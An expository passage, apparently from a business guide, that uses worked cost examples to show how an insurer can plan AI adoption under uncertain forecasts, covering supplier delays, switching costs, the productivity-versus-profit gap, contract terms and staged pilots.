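In December 2026, for example, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to strengthen its safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its own safety standards. A customer could hardly have predicted either delay from a chart of test scores. If the insurer had to replace its readers with temporary staff at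 $14,000 a month, a six-week delay would cost it $21,000.

A forecast is still useful for deciding when to look again. If the trend suggests that a model could pass by April, he can book staff time for a test then and keep the readers until a system actually passes.

Constant switching is another way to overcorrect. Suppose moving to a rival's system costs the insurer $12,000 in retraining, testing and new instructions, and would save an extra $1,500 a month. The insurer would need eight months to recover its money. Mathur also reports Amodei's view that only a few months often separate the leading US companies, so the existing supplier might catch up before the move had paid for itself. The insurer should switch only for a larger saving, or for something its current supplier can't offer.

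### Capability and business value

An organisation can also be right that AI has become more capable and still overestimate what it will gain. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

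One possible reason is that writing code is only part of the work. Suppose it takes up 36% of the time a release takes, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing problems. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a release that used to take 100 days takes about 77, so the team can produce 30% more. The 36% is chosen to fit, and the real cause may be different. Developers may also be writing more code than they need.

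The insurer should look for the same limit in its own work. If a clerk spends ten minutes reading an invoice and then waits nine days for the hospital to confirm it, faster reading won't get the customer paid noticeably sooner. It might still save wages, but the insurer gains the $10,000 a month only if it pays for fewer hours or gives the clerks other useful work. The insurer should time each claim from start to finish, before and after the change, because the developers in METR's study believed AI had saved them time on jobs that took longer with it.

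McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found a similar gap between use and profit. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents had risen from 27% to 40% in a year. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was still 37%.

Those figures show that a manager can't treat wider adoption as evidence of profit, but they don't show that agents are useless. Companies may pay for the change a year or more before they benefit, and the number of companies reporting any effect can stay level while the effect itself grows. The manager also can't infer from the missing profit whether a system can read invoices, which is a question about capability. The register should record capability and financial benefit separately. "Reads 48 of 50 invoices correctly" and "cut the cost of a claim by $3" need different evidence,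 and either could be true without the other.

### Choices that allow for a wrong forecast

The insurer still has to sign contracts before it knows how fast AI will improve. Suppose an invoice reader has passed the test, and its supplier offers it for $2,000 a month on a two-year contract or $2,600 a month with no commitment. The two-year contract costs $48,000 in total, and the monthly plan would cost more only if the insurer kept it for longer than 18 months. If the insurer has a 50% chance of wanting to leave after nine months, and otherwise stays for the full two years, the monthly plan costs $42,900 on average, which is less than the two-year contract even though its monthly price is 30% higher.

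A long contract can still be sensible if it lets the insurer leave when a system fails an agreed test, or if it requires the supplier to include every new model at the same price. The insurer should check how the contract defines "new model", since a supplier may offer a smaller version and keep the best one for a more expensive tier.

The insurer can limit the damage from a wrong decision by expanding its pilot in stages. For the first month, the system could read invoices alongside the clerks without affecting any payments. In the second month, it could handle a tenth of the invoices below $200, with a clerk checking every figure. The insurer would write down the result needed to move to each new stage and the result that would return the system to an earlier one. A staged pilot is slower than buying for everyone at once, and each extra month costs $10,000. But if the system fails in the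 second month, the mistakes will affect only a few small claims.

The insurer can also make the model easy to replace. It should keep its test invoices, instructions and past answers in its own files rather than only in the supplier's product, and put the model's name in one setting instead of dozens of programs. When it switches, it can keep the old system available for a few weeks in case the new one fails on something the test didn't cover. Two clerks should continue to read some invoices by hand every week, so that the insurer can still pay claims if a supplier withdraws a model or an update makes it worse.
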